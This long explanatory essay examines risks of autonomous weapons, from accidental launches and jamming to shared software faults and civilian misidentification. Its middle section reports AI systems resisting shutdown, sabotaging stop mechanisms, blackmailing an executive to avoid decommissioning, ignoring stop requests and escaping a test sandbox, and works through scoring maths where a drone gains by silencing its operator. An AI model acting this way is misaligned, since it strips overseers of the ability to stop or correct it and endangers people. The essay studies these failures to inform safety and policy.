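The launch was a human error. Chen reports in *MND explains cause of missile incident* that the defence ministry found a chief petty officer had misunderstood the orders for a drill and left a junior petty officer, Kao Chia-chun, alone in the operations room. Only two of the ship's four missiles had safety devices, but Kao connected all four to the plugs that carry launch orders. He then rehearsed the whole launch procedure and hit the launch button by accident. Taiwan's Control Yuan, a state watchdog, found that the console had been in combat mode and that the navy still had no drill manual for the missile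 almost six years after putting it on ships of this class.

An unnamed ministry official told Defense News (2016) that Kao had given the missile a simulated target 40 nautical miles (74 km) away. The missile steers itself towards a target's expected position and then searches with its own radar (CSIS, *Hsiung Feng III*). There was no warship there, and the radar picked up the fishing boat. The missile homed in on it "just as it is designed to do", according to The War Zone's *Fishing Boat Hit by Accidentally Fired Taiwanese Supersonic Anti-Ship Missile*. The official was surprised that it had worked so well against a carbon-fibre boat that reflects little radar.

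A missile like this is normally semi-autonomous, but this time nobody had picked a real ship, so it in effect selected its own target.

The crew had very little time to correct the mistake. The missile came down more than two minutes after launch, according to Central News Agency's *Accidental firing of missile likely due to human error* (2016). That might have been long enough to send a self-destruct command, but the ministry said it fitted self-destruct devices only for formal exercises, as reported in Taipei Times' *Ministry seeks to debunk missile launch conspiracies* (2016). A court later sentenced three navy men to between 14 months and two years in prison, according to Taipei Times' *Three jailed for deadly missile blunder* (2017).

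The missile could reach boats far from the harbour and nobody could recall it, but it carried only one warhead, which limited the damage. Malicious software has no such limit because it can copy itself. Scharre's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (CNAS, 2026) describes two examples. Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, spread to computers in 150 countries, but safeguards in its design kept it from damaging them. NotPetya, which Russia released against Ukraine in 2017, lacked such safeguards and did $10 billion of damage worldwide. Neither program fired a weapon, but together they suggest that built-in limits can matter more than how far a weapon spreads.

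### Weapons that stay active for years

A landmine can explode only once and cannot move, but it can remain dangerous for years. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, retired US Air Force officer Dean Korsak compares mines with autonomous weapons and says that a mine, once in place, "cannot distinguish friend from foe and is difficult to control or recall".

The *Landmine Monitor 2026*, an annual count by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, recorded 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and unexploded ordnance in 2025 (Los Angeles Times, *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high*, 2026). At least 1,955 of them died (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Mørkt år for minerydding*, 2026). The total was 10% higher than in 2024 (The National, *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria*, 2026). Civilians made up 84% of the casualties.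 Half of the civilians whose ages were recorded were children (Arab News, *Children made up half of civilian mine casualties in 2025, report says*, 2026).

Syria is the clearest example of harm that continues after the weapons have lost their military purpose. Casualties there rose by more than 50% in 2025, to 1,602, as people returned home after the fall of the Assad government. Myanmar had more, with 1,891, but its civil war continues and both sides are still laying mines. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes part of the global toll to new use and production. The toll also includes casualties from shells and bombs that failed to explode when fired or dropped, so it doesn't measure the harm from old mines alone.

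The comparison between mines and autonomous weapons fails in several ways. A drone's battery usually runs out within hours, which limits how long it can be out of control, and mines have no such limit. Armies also use mines in enormous numbers. The National reported that Poland, which has withdrawn from the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, intends to acquire almost 15 million. And a typical mine responds to pressure or a tripwire, no matter who sets it off. TRENDS's *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI* suggests that an autonomous weapon might be able to tell civilians from combatants, although a small drone's camera often can't provide enough information for this.

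An autonomous weapon can be harder to avoid than a mine. People can fence off a known minefield, and those who stay outside it are safe, but a drone that searches for targets can go to where people are.

Some failed drones become something like mines. Two of the Russian drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia came down intact, and a drone lying in a field with a live warhead is unexploded ordnance. Scharre also compares an autonomous weapon that ignores commands to a "mad guard dog", an idea he credits to the UN disarmament researcher John Borrie. People would have to keep away from the area the weapon patrolled even if it never attacked anyone.

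### How jamming removes the means of recall

Most remotely piloted drones need a two-way radio link to send video to the pilot and receive commands. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, and if the noise reaching the drone is strong enough, the drone can no longer pick out the pilot's signal. The drone's designers have to decide in advance what it will do if it loses that signal.

Scharre describes three ways a drone might act after its communications link fails. A "fail-safe" drone attacks only targets that a person has already approved. A "fail-dangerous" drone may also use limited force to defend itself. A "fail-deadly" drone may attack targets that nobody has approved, so jamming turns it into an autonomous weapon with no supervisor.

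Jamming gives armies a strong reason to choose the fail-deadly option, which lets a drone keep attacking new targets after it loses its link. If a drone can't do this, the enemy can protect every new target by jamming the link. AI-guided drones in Ukraine can increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). British defence officials were also considering dropping the requirement that people always choose the targets, and one argued that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop."

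Designers can also leave out the control link, as Russia apparently did with the antenna-less drones at Zaporizhzhia, but then no operator can call off an attack.

An operator with a working link to a weapon can divert it seconds before impact. On 17 April 1999, during the Kosovo war, the crew of an American F-15E launched a guided weapon at the reported position of a Serbian radar and steered it using video from the weapon's nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and showed what looked like a church steeple. Three seconds before impact, the weapons officer diverted the weapon into an empty field. The recording later confirmed that the building was a church, and nobody could positively identify a radar in the footage.

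A weapon flying to the same coordinates without a link would probably have hit the church. An autonomous weapon might have avoided it if its software had recognised that there was no radar to attack. The crew could see that the situation did not match their orders without needing software trained to recognise churches, and they could still act on what they saw.

Scharre thinks a person could still approve a drone's targets when the enemy is jamming communications. Some radios resist jamming, although they have a shorter range and carry less data. A drone could use one to send a single picture to a person in a nearby aircraft, who would approve or reject the target. For this reason, he doubted in 2016 that armies would have much need for autonomous weapons to attack enemy forces. His solution still looks reasonable for an expensive aircraft, but less so for cheap drones sent out in large numbers,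 because the radio and the nearby aircraft could cost far more than the drone.

Scharre calls cutting the link to keep hackers out a strange choice. Malicious software could still get in during maintenance, for example from an infected USB stick, and the operators would then have no way to retake control.

If operators have no link to the weapon, the damage depends on limits set before launch, such as how long the weapon may fly. A drone that flies at 100 km/h for an hour could reach any point within 100 km, which puts about 31,400 square kilometres at risk. Halving the flight time would cut that area to a quarter, about 7,900 square kilometres.

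### When every copy fails together

The number of copies matters most when they share a fault, which engineers call a *common-mode failure*. Suppose an army flies 400 drones a day, and each has a 5% chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, about 20 drones will fail on an average day, and between 11 and 29 will fail on roughly 95% of days. The chance that all 400 fail on the same day is 0.05 to the power of 400, which is effectively zero.

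Suppose instead that all 400 drones have the same software fault, and that a particular condition triggers it on one day in 20. The condition could be a kind of weather, a date or a new type of enemy jammer. All 400 drones fail that day and none fail on the other 19, so the average is still 20 failures a day.

| | Independent failures | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 20 | 20 |
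| Typical day | About 20 | 0 |
| Worst day in a typical 20 | About 30 | 400 |

The army with independent failures would see some every day, and its commanders could ground the drones or restrict them to areas without civilians. The army with the shared fault might fly for weeks without trouble, become confident and start using the drones near towns. It would not learn of the fault until all 400 drones were already in the air.

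Tests can easily miss a shared fault. If the army tests all 400 drones on a single day, there is a 95% chance that the trigger will be absent and every drone will pass. For this fault, those 400 tests amount to only one. After ten separate days of testing, there is still a 60% chance that the fault hasn't appeared. The army would need 59 days to have a 95% chance of seeing it. If the trigger never occurs at the test site, testing there won't reveal the fault.

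Eight American F-22 fighters had a similar failure on their first deployment to the Pacific. All their onboard computer systems shut down when they crossed the International Date Line, and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. Everyone knew about the date line, but testers had not discovered how the software would react to it. The fault did not make the aircraft attack anyone, so it is evidence only that identical software can fail in every copy at once.

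A large program almost certainly contains faults. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has sometimes reduced to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even at the lower rates it would contain roughly 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Presumably most do little harm and very few could cause a wrong attack, but every weapon running the same software has the same errors.

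An enemy could make a shared fault much more dangerous. Weather triggers a fault at random, but an enemy who discovers one can wait to trigger it until hundreds of drones are flying near something valuable. The danger would then be much greater than "one day in 20" suggests.

Scharre considers human variety a natural protection against failures of this kind, because thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. This is generally true, but he probably overstates it. The Army had trained all its Patriot crews to trust the system, and a false intelligence report can mislead a whole force. He also gives little weight to how quickly shared software can be fixed. Once engineers find a fault, they can correct it in every copy, whereas retraining thousands of soldiers takes much longer.

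The odds are also harder to know than they appear in the example. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's engineers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, and its managers at about 1 in 100,000. NASA lost Columbia fewer than 100 missions later, which suggests that the engineers were closer. A military buying autonomous weapons could face the same disagreement, and those who want the weapons may be more likely to believe the lower figure.

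### Could opposing weapons set each other off?

The failures described so far each began with a fault or a mistake on one side, but two weapons can also cause a disaster together when each is following its own instructions. In 2003, an F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery because its radar had locked on to him. Neither side wanted a fight, but each had equipment that identified the other as a possible threat.

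With autonomous weapons, this could happen much faster. Suppose two countries in a crisis send armed drones to patrol the same border, and both allow the drones to fire in self-defense. A drone from one country turns sharply to avoid a bird, and a drone from the other classifies the turn as an attack and fires. Nearby drones on both sides detect the shot and fire too, and some of their missiles fall on a village. Neither government has decided to fight, and perhaps no component has malfunctioned. Scharre warns that sending an autonomous drone on patrol in peacetime could amount to delegating the decision to start a war.

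He bases this warning partly on the sociologist Charles Perrow's *normal accident theory*. Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable over time in systems that are both complex and "tightly coupled". The parts of a complex system interact in ways that nobody foresaw, and tight coupling lets a failure spread from part to part before people can intervene.

The standard example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have revealed it. Another valve then opened to release pressure and stuck open, and its warning light failed. All this took 13 seconds, but the operators needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover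 the open one.

Opposing weapons add a further difficulty, because neither army knows how the other's software works and they can't test the two together. Scharre compares this to the stock market, where competing firms also keep their trading programs secret. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, concluded that an automated program had started the crash by completing a large sale in 20 minutes instead of the usual several hours. Other firms' high-speed trading programs reacted to the sale and drove prices down faster than people could respond.

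Others dispute this explanation. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a London trader with using software to manipulate the market, and an official at another regulator said the trader was "at least significantly responsible" for an imbalance that helped cause the crash. Independent researchers found several contributing causes. Scharre acknowledges the dispute but thinks the trading programs at least made the crash worse. If the trader did contribute, the crash was partly caused by someone deliberately exploiting predictable machines, which enemies would also try to do in war.

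A more serious objection is that weapons are physical objects. A trading program can place another order in a fraction of a second, while even a supersonic missile took more than two minutes to reach the fishing boat off Taiwan. Drones also run out of ammunition. Trading programs all receive the same prices, so a sudden fall affects them all at once, but a drone in one valley may not detect a fight in the next. These differences make a sudden chain reaction across a whole front less likely than a market crash. They reduce the risk less in a small area crowded with drones, or when weapons share sensor data over a network.

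Normal accident theory has critics. It predicts that an accident will happen eventually, but not when or how often, so it can't be used to estimate how many people autonomous weapons will kill. Some organisations have also run dangerous systems with very few accidents. The US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. It then introduced a strict safety programme called SUBSAFE, and by 2016 it had lost no SUBSAFE-certified submarines. Scharre doubts that many militaries could match this with autonomous weapons. The submarine force is unusual even within the US military, and Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents.

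People can slow a chain reaction if they have time to think. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that five American nuclear missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to decide what to do. He thought it made no sense for the United States to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, so he reported a malfunction. He was right, as satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches. In *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* (Foreign Affairs, 2024), Scharre predicts that competition will probably make war too fast for people to have time to think.

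After the flash crash, American regulators introduced measures such as "circuit breakers", which halt trading when prices fall too fast. On one day in August 2015, they tripped more than 1,000 times. No outside authority can halt two armies in the same way. Each army could program its own weapons to stop firing when events move unexpectedly fast, but it would have to accept that the enemy's weapons might keep firing.

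## Could a weapon pursue its goal against its operators' orders?

A weapon that nobody can recall may still be carrying out its last orders. The drone in a false story that went viral in 2023 had a working radio link but attacked the person giving it orders. The story illustrates a real problem in training AI systems. The problem matters more for weapons now that companies are connecting language models to armed drones.

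### The story of the drone that killed its operator

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told the story at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in late May 2023. He said of a drone that "we were training it in simulation" to attack surface-to-air missile sites. The drone earned points for each site it destroyed, but an operator sometimes told it to hold fire. DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn* quotes him as saying that the drone "killed the operator because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective." In his account, when the trainers began deducting points for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the orders.

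The society published his remarks, and headlines about a "killer" drone followed. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* quotes a correction the society added on 2 June, in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and said the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. The Air Force also denied running any such simulation.

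Hamilton still called the scenario "a plausible outcome" and said the Air Force didn't need to run the experiment to realise that, according to The War Zone. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that he didn't think it could have happened as Hamilton described, and that the Pentagon's review process would have caught it. A review might well keep such a drone out of service, but that doesn't make the behaviour implausible during training.

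Paul Scharre, who was also sceptical of the story, told DefenseScoop that AI systems trained with points often do surprising things because they follow their instructions too literally or find a loophole in the scoring. One program learning to play Tetris paused the game just before the last brick fell, so that it could never lose. Scharre said such surprises rarely happen because a system understands its situation and turns on its controllers.

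### How a score can reward disobedience

Hamilton was describing *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a score. An automatic procedure then makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. The program doesn't need to understand why an action scored well, and anything the designers left out of the score doesn't affect what it learns.

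Suppose a drone earns 10 points for each missile site it destroys. Before each attack the operator can call it off, and does so 30% of the time. If the operator says nothing, the drone attacks. A drone that always obeys will average 7 points per site. A drone that first destroys the radio tower can't be called off, so it can attack every site. If the fuel and time for the detour reduce its score by one point, it will score 9 points at a single site, 2 more than it would average by obeying.

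More generally, let *R* be the points for a site, *q* the chance of being called off and *c* the cost of silencing the operator. For one site:

- obeying earns (1 − *q*) × *R*
- silencing the operator earns *R* − *c*

Silencing the operator therefore scores more whenever *c* is less than *q* × *R*, which is 3 points in this example.

Longer missions increase the incentive to destroy the tower, because the drone has to destroy it only once. Over ten sites, obeying earns 70 points on average and destroying the tower earns 99. If the operator called off only 5% of attacks, obeying would score more at one site (9.5 against 9) but less over ten (95 against 99). A drone trained and tested only on short missions, with an operator who rarely called off attacks, could therefore seem obedient even though the same scoring would reward disobedience on a long mission.

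The table shows how changes to the scoring affect the average result at one site.

| Scoring rule | Obeys the operator | Destroys the tower, then attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points per site destroyed | 7 | 9 |
| Same, but minus 100 for killing the operator | 7 | 9 |
| 10 per site, and 10 for holding fire when told to | 10 | 9 |
| 10 per site, and 15 for holding fire when told to | 11.5 | 9 |
| 10 per site, but only if the operator approved the attack | 7 | −1 |

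The penalty for killing the operator doesn't help, because it rules out only one way of blocking the operator's orders. Designers could also penalize destroying the radio tower, but the drone might then score more by flying behind a hill where the signal doesn't reach.

Awarding points for obeying a stop order works better. If holding fire earns as much as destroying the site, the drone gains nothing by silencing the operator. But if holding fire earned more, say 15 points, the drone would score most when the operator called off every attack. Training could then reward it for provoking stop orders, perhaps by aiming at a school bus until the operator objected.

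Under the last rule, a drone needs approval for each target, so it can't earn any more points after killing or otherwise silencing its operator. Hamilton's story therefore works only if the drone may attack without approval. A drone that needs approval might still score more by obtaining approvals it shouldn't get, for example by sending the operator only the most incriminating picture of a doubtful target. The rule also makes the weapon semi-autonomous, so an enemy could stop its attacks by jamming its link to the operator.

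The example doesn't explain how a program finds a loophole. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the program has to find it by chance during training, so the simulator must contain an operator or a tower that the drone can destroy. Designers could leave both out, but then the drone would also never practise obeying a stop order. In service, the drone would receive no points and would only repeat the kinds of behaviour that scored well in training.

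### Which weapons this could apply to

Most autonomous weapons in use today have no plan that a stop order would interrupt. An image recogniser's outputs during training don't affect whether anyone switches it off, so the training can't reward it for avoiding being switched off. The drones at Zaporizhzhia, which seem to have combined a recogniser with simple steering, could kill the wrong people but could not plan ways around their operators' orders. The same is true of the Phalanx, which follows rules that programmers wrote.

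Software that learns to fly by reinforcement learning more closely resembles Hamilton's drone. In 2023, a racing drone trained this way beat expert human pilots. Such a program can exploit gaps in its scoring, but if it controls only the aircraft's movements, it has few ways to interfere with an operator.

A planning program compares possible sequences of actions and chooses the one with the highest predicted score. If its model of the battlefield includes the radio tower and the effect of stop orders, it could predict that destroying the tower would raise its score, even if it had never tried this.

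Language models can also make plans when developers connect them to tools and let them act as agents. Their training text covers passwords, radio links and shutdown commands, so they may find a way around an order without trial and error. That knowledge can also make them safer, because a language model can follow an unexpected instruction such as "stop, there are children on the road", while a drone trained only to score points would need a signal its designers had planned.

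### Language models and armed drones

In February 2026, the American start-up Scout AI showed language-model technology directing an armed drone. As Jacobs describes in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, the company gave its system a command phrase at a test site in central California. A model with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) planned the mission and assigned tasks to models about a tenth of that size, which ran on a ground vehicle and its drones. The vehicle drove to its waypoint and released the drones, one of which destroyed an unarmed truck with an explosive charge. Nobody intervened during the strike. Scout AI (2026) said the demonstration used real hardware, with no scripted control.

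Scout AI retrains general-purpose models for mission planning and perception. Its technology chief, Collin Otis, said the company designed the software to follow defined rules of engagement. At the time, Scout AI had four Pentagon contracts and expected the system to need at least another year before it was ready for use. The strike went to plan, so it doesn't show how the models would respond to an order to stop halfway through.

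The Pentagon is also paying for such software. In January 2026 it opened a contest worth up to $100 million for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator", which would turn a commander's spoken or written orders into coordinated action by many unmanned vehicles (Jamison 2026, *DIU, DAWG & Navy Launch $100M Prize Challenge for Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator*). The later stages cover sharing information about targets and, eventually, "launch to termination", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*. The Pentagon plans to publish the results when the contest ends (ExecutiveGov, *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*).

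AI companies have offered to do different amounts of the work in the Pentagon's drone swarm competition. Two successful bids included an open-source OpenAI model. People familiar with the plans said it would only translate voice commands into digital instructions, and would not fly the drones or choose targets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon’s drone swarm competition* (2026). Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons, bid unsuccessfully to have its Claude model translate a commander's intent and coordinate the fleet. It did not propose that Claude choose targets, and a person could have stopped the system. SpaceX and xAI are reportedly working together on their whole entry, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. Several defence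 officials told Bloomberg that generative AI should translate commands and not control the drones' behaviour.

Limiting a language model to translation removes most of its opportunities to pursue a goal of its own, but it could still accidentally mistranslate or delay an order to stop. A diagram in one of the bids places OpenAI's software between the human operator and the machines, so stop orders might pass through the model. A separate stop command that bypasses it would be safer.

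### Do language models obey orders to stop?

In experiments on computers, some language models have disabled the mechanism meant to shut them down so that they could finish a task. Schlatter and colleagues (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, tested 13 models in more than 100,000 trials. Some models sabotaged the mechanism in up to 97% of trials, even when explicitly instructed not to interfere with it. The rate varied widely between models and also depended on how the instruction was worded. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, than when it was in the user's message.

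*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a similar test by Palisade Research, an American AI safety group, in which a language model controlled a robot dog patrolling a room with a red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN". When the model saw a person press the button, it prevented the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation, for example by changing the relevant computer code. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced the behaviour in simulation but did not eliminate it. With only ten physical trials, the true rate for the physical robot could plausibly be anywhere between about 7% and 65%.

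Palisade's researchers think a drive to complete the assigned task is a more likely cause of these results than a desire to survive, according to ScienceAlert. Researchers at Google DeepMind offered a simpler explanation, summarised by BlueDot, that the instructions told models both to finish their work and to permit a shutdown without making clear which took priority. Ambiguity probably explains some of the results, given how much the wording mattered, but it is less convincing when a model has been told plainly not to interfere and still does so in nearly every trial.

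The cause matters to engineers because they could fix ambiguous instructions by rewriting them but might have to retrain a model that puts its task first. It matters much less to people the weapon might hit, because soldiers also give hurried and ambiguous orders, and a weapon that stops only when an order is worded correctly would be unsafe either way.

Language models have also harmed people in simulations. *The Law of Stop* (2026) cites an Anthropic study in which leading models, placed in a fictional company and threatened with decommissioning, blackmailed the executive responsible in 79% to 96% of runs. In a deliberately extreme version, most were willing to cancel an emergency alert that would have saved his life. Researchers designed these situations to provoke bad behaviour, so the percentages don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use. Developers have also released newer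 models since the early shutdown experiments of 2025.

Scharre, writing for CNAS, describes a case outside the laboratory in which an AI agent deleted emails from a Meta safety researcher's inbox and ignored her requests to stop. He also cites tests in which AI systems lied, manipulated files and tried to copy themselves to avoid deletion. He argues that such "scheming" is a new kind of insider threat for armed forces and requires new ways of evaluating and monitoring AI.

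Engineers can limit what a language model does without relying on it to obey. Javier Noé Ramos Silva and Peter Burke built software that lets language models fly unarmed drones but treats the model as an "untrusted commander". A separate program checks every command and enforces a boundary on where the drone may fly. In *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026), they report that no drone left the permitted zone in 110 trials designed to test that boundary. This result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%. Because the trials tested the boundary, they provide little evidence of whether the models would obey an order to stop.

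In the same project, eight of the eleven models completed at least 90% of six simulated flying missions, but they did worse when they had to keep track of a long task. A fixed script completed a 37.8-minute mission, while language models supervising the same mission failed in six of nine scored trials. A weapon could therefore depart from its orders because a model had lost track of them, even if its goal did not conflict with its operator's.

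*The Law of Stop* points out that people can halt an AI agent through the conventional software around it, by closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces. This works less well for a drone in flight. In one of their tests, Ramos Silva and Burke shut down the program directing a drone in the middle of a survey, and the drone kept flying. That is useful when a mapping drone loses contact, but an armed drone built the same way could carry out an attack after someone had halted the model that ordered it. If the model runs on the drone itself, as in Scout AI's demonstration, jamming may leave operators without a connection they can use to stop it.

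In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped the closed environment where the company was testing their hacking skills and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026) treats this as a warning about armed drones. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own will, but considers such software dangerous anyway.

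The incident is relevant to weapons because capable agents went beyond limits that their developers had set and expected to hold. The agents didn't need to be conscious or resent anyone to do this, and neither would a weapon. But they were being tested on hacking and could reach computers to attack. A drone that can only recognise trucks and steer towards them has no comparable way to escape its limits, although an agent directing a hundred drones over a network might.

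### Are autonomous weapons and AI safety separate problems?

Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in October 2026, Horowitz and Kahn argue that language models and autonomous weapons are separate subjects. They say a weapon needs software that does a narrow, well-defined job and can run on the weapon itself. They don't yet see what a language model would add, and expect it to greatly increase the testing needed to prove that the weapon works. They also think that confusing the two subjects can produce bad law, and they complain that the Senate's draft defence bill contains dozens of pages of detailed rules on the Pentagon's use of AI and autonomous weapons.

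Horowitz had made a related argument to Schneider in March. An autonomous weapon usually has to work without a data link, so a model that runs only in a distant data centre can't control one. Even if engineers could fit a language model onto a weapon, he found it hard to imagine the weapon passing the Pentagon's review. At the time, he said, the Pentagon was not using language models to power autonomous weapons.

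OpenAI relies on a similar distinction. According to Transformer, the company says keeping its models in the cloud and off "edge devices", such as computers aboard weapons, will enforce its ban on their use in fully autonomous weapons. This is a real obstacle for models it keeps on its own servers, but a weaker one for open-source models like the one in the drone contest, which other people can run on their own computers.

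Others see the two problems converging. The forum essay *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* argues that unpredictability and loss of control are central to both. It argues that the danger comes from incompetence in early versions and competence in later ones, and warns that competition could push developers of either technology to neglect safety. Scharre's comparison of scheming AI to an insider threat also suggests that the problems converge, because an insider can do harm without being a weapon.

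Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as part of the weapon, which Horowitz and Kahn also dispute with Bondar and Mande of CSIS. Suppose a language model in a command post assigns targets to 50 drones, each carrying only a simple image recogniser. The drones couldn't plan to evade a stop order, but the language model might. If the drones attack whatever it assigns without a person's approval, people on the ground face the risks of both the language model and the image recognisers.

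Horowitz and Kahn are right about most weapons now in service, including the drones that have probably killed civilians in Ukraine. Better target recognition and tighter limits on where these weapons may search would do more good than research into scheming. Their argument is weaker for the systems that companies are now building. Horowitz told Schneider that the distinction between cloud and onboard software depended on "where the technology is right now", and Scout AI had already flown drones with 10-billion-parameter models aboard. Jamming also gives armies a reason to put more capable software on their weapons.

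## Would autonomous weapons kill fewer civilians than human forces do?

Even a faulty autonomous weapon could save lives if the soldiers it replaced would have made more mistakes. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued this in a 2010 article, *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. He argued that a robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold fire until the target is confirmed, even if it risks being destroyed. It feels no fear or anger, never tires, and can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can. He also thought it would avoid "scenario fulfillment", the human tendency to fit new information to existing expectations, which may have misled the crew who shot down Iran Air Flight 655.

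Arkin cited a US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq in 2006. About one in ten admitted needlessly hitting civilians or damaging their property, and those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. He did not think the machines of the time could do better, and he has supported a moratorium on autonomous weapons until they can.

The US National Security Commission on AI, which advised Congress, was more confident. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* (2021), it argued that more accurate target recognition could reduce misidentification, which it called the leading cause of inadvertent attacks in combat. It said developers must design and test the weapon properly and a human must authorise its use. It also warned that if people had to approve every step of an attack, commanders might turn to unguided weapons that kill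 more bystanders. The commission did not give an error rate for any autonomous weapon.

When Schneider compared autonomous weapons to Waymo's self-driving taxis, Michael Horowitz replied that a system that hits its intended target more reliably than an "18-year-old on their fifth cigarette" seems like a better weapon, provided that a person remains accountable for using it. He added that today's guided weapons, many of them partly autonomous, are far more accurate than the area bombing of the Second World War.

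### How often people misidentify civilians

The best-known evidence on human error comes from Larry Lewis, who has spent years analysing civilian casualties for the US military. In a 2018 report for CNA, a non-profit research organisation, he wrote that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. In these cases, troops attacked civilians they mistook for military targets. Most of the rest were bystanders hurt in attacks on real targets.

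In May 2011, US soldiers in Kunar province saw people apparently digging on a ridge, one with what looked like a weapon slung across the back. The soldiers' post had been attacked every day for a week, and the commander approved a strike in self-defence. The people were children cutting grass with sickles. The strike killed one girl and wounded four others.

This case fits Arkin's argument well. Software might also have mistaken a sickle for a rifle, but a robot could have waited to see whether anyone opened fire. Shootings at checkpoints and near convoys in Iraq also support the argument. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) reports that such incidents caused more than 500 civilian casualties in the first half of 2005, and that troops tended to fire at vehicles from much farther away than self-defence required.

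However, having time to wait does not always prevent civilian casualties. In February 2010, the crew of a Predator drone in Uruzgan province watched a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours. The crew was in no danger, and the vehicles had moved to about 12 km from the nearest US troops. Analysts watching the same video had told the crew that children were present, but the crew did not tell the ground force that was deciding whether to attack. Helicopters fired on the vehicles, causing 23 civilian casualties.

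Lewis also found that drone strikes in Afghanistan caused civilian casualties ten times as often as strikes by manned aircraft. This is surprising if removing the crew from danger makes attacks more careful. He attributed it to complicated chains of command, poor information sharing, and a belief in the drones' precision that led forces to adopt inadequate procedures. People piloted these drones, so the figure is not an error rate for autonomous weapons. It also comes from classified data covering only mid-2010 to mid-2011, according to a Guardian interview quoted by emptywheel. But commanders could also adopt inadequate procedures for autonomous weapons if they believed the weapons were precise.

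Lewis found that misidentification causes half the casualties, but calculating an error rate also requires the total number of attacks. Suppose that 20 attacks harm civilians and ten of them involve misidentification. If the force made 1,000 attacks in all, it misidentified civilians in 1% of them, but if it made 10,000, the rate was 0.1%. A buyer therefore can't use Lewis's figure to determine how accurate an autonomous weapon must be to outperform soldiers.

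The figure suggests a rough limit on what better recognition could achieve. Even software that never mistook a civilian for a fighter would have prevented only about half of the civilian casualties in Afghanistan, unless it also noticed bystanders. Lewis and Ilachinski found that a leading cause of civilian harm in recent US operations was people moving into the target area just before impact, often while drone operators had zoomed in and could not see them. A program monitoring the wider area could warn the operator, or an autonomous weapon could turn away.

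The records behind these findings have gaps, and outsiders can't check most of the military data. Small Wars Journal reports that a public US database omitted at least 456 airstrikes in Afghanistan in 2016 alone. Lewis and Ilachinski say in one passage that they drew on about 2,000 incidents and in another that they drew on several thousand. Misidentification may also be more common than the records suggest, because troops who kill a farmer they mistook for a fighter may record him as a fighter, and the entry may never be corrected.

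Human forces can also improve. After commanders in Afghanistan changed their rules and planning in 2009, civilian harm fell by 20% within a year, and Lewis found no apparent loss of mission effectiveness. An autonomous weapon that caused less civilian harm than troops did in 2008 might therefore be no improvement on the troops of 2011.

### The school in Minab

Two American missiles hit the primary school in Minab on the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian casualties, has identified at least 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13. Iranian state media put the death toll at 168, and many reports repeated that figure, but the local prosecutor revised it to 156 in April, counting a six-month-old fetus.

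The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission concluded the school building was "the intended point of impact", so the missiles appear to have been accurate. Their accuracy did not protect the children because the error was in the choice of target.

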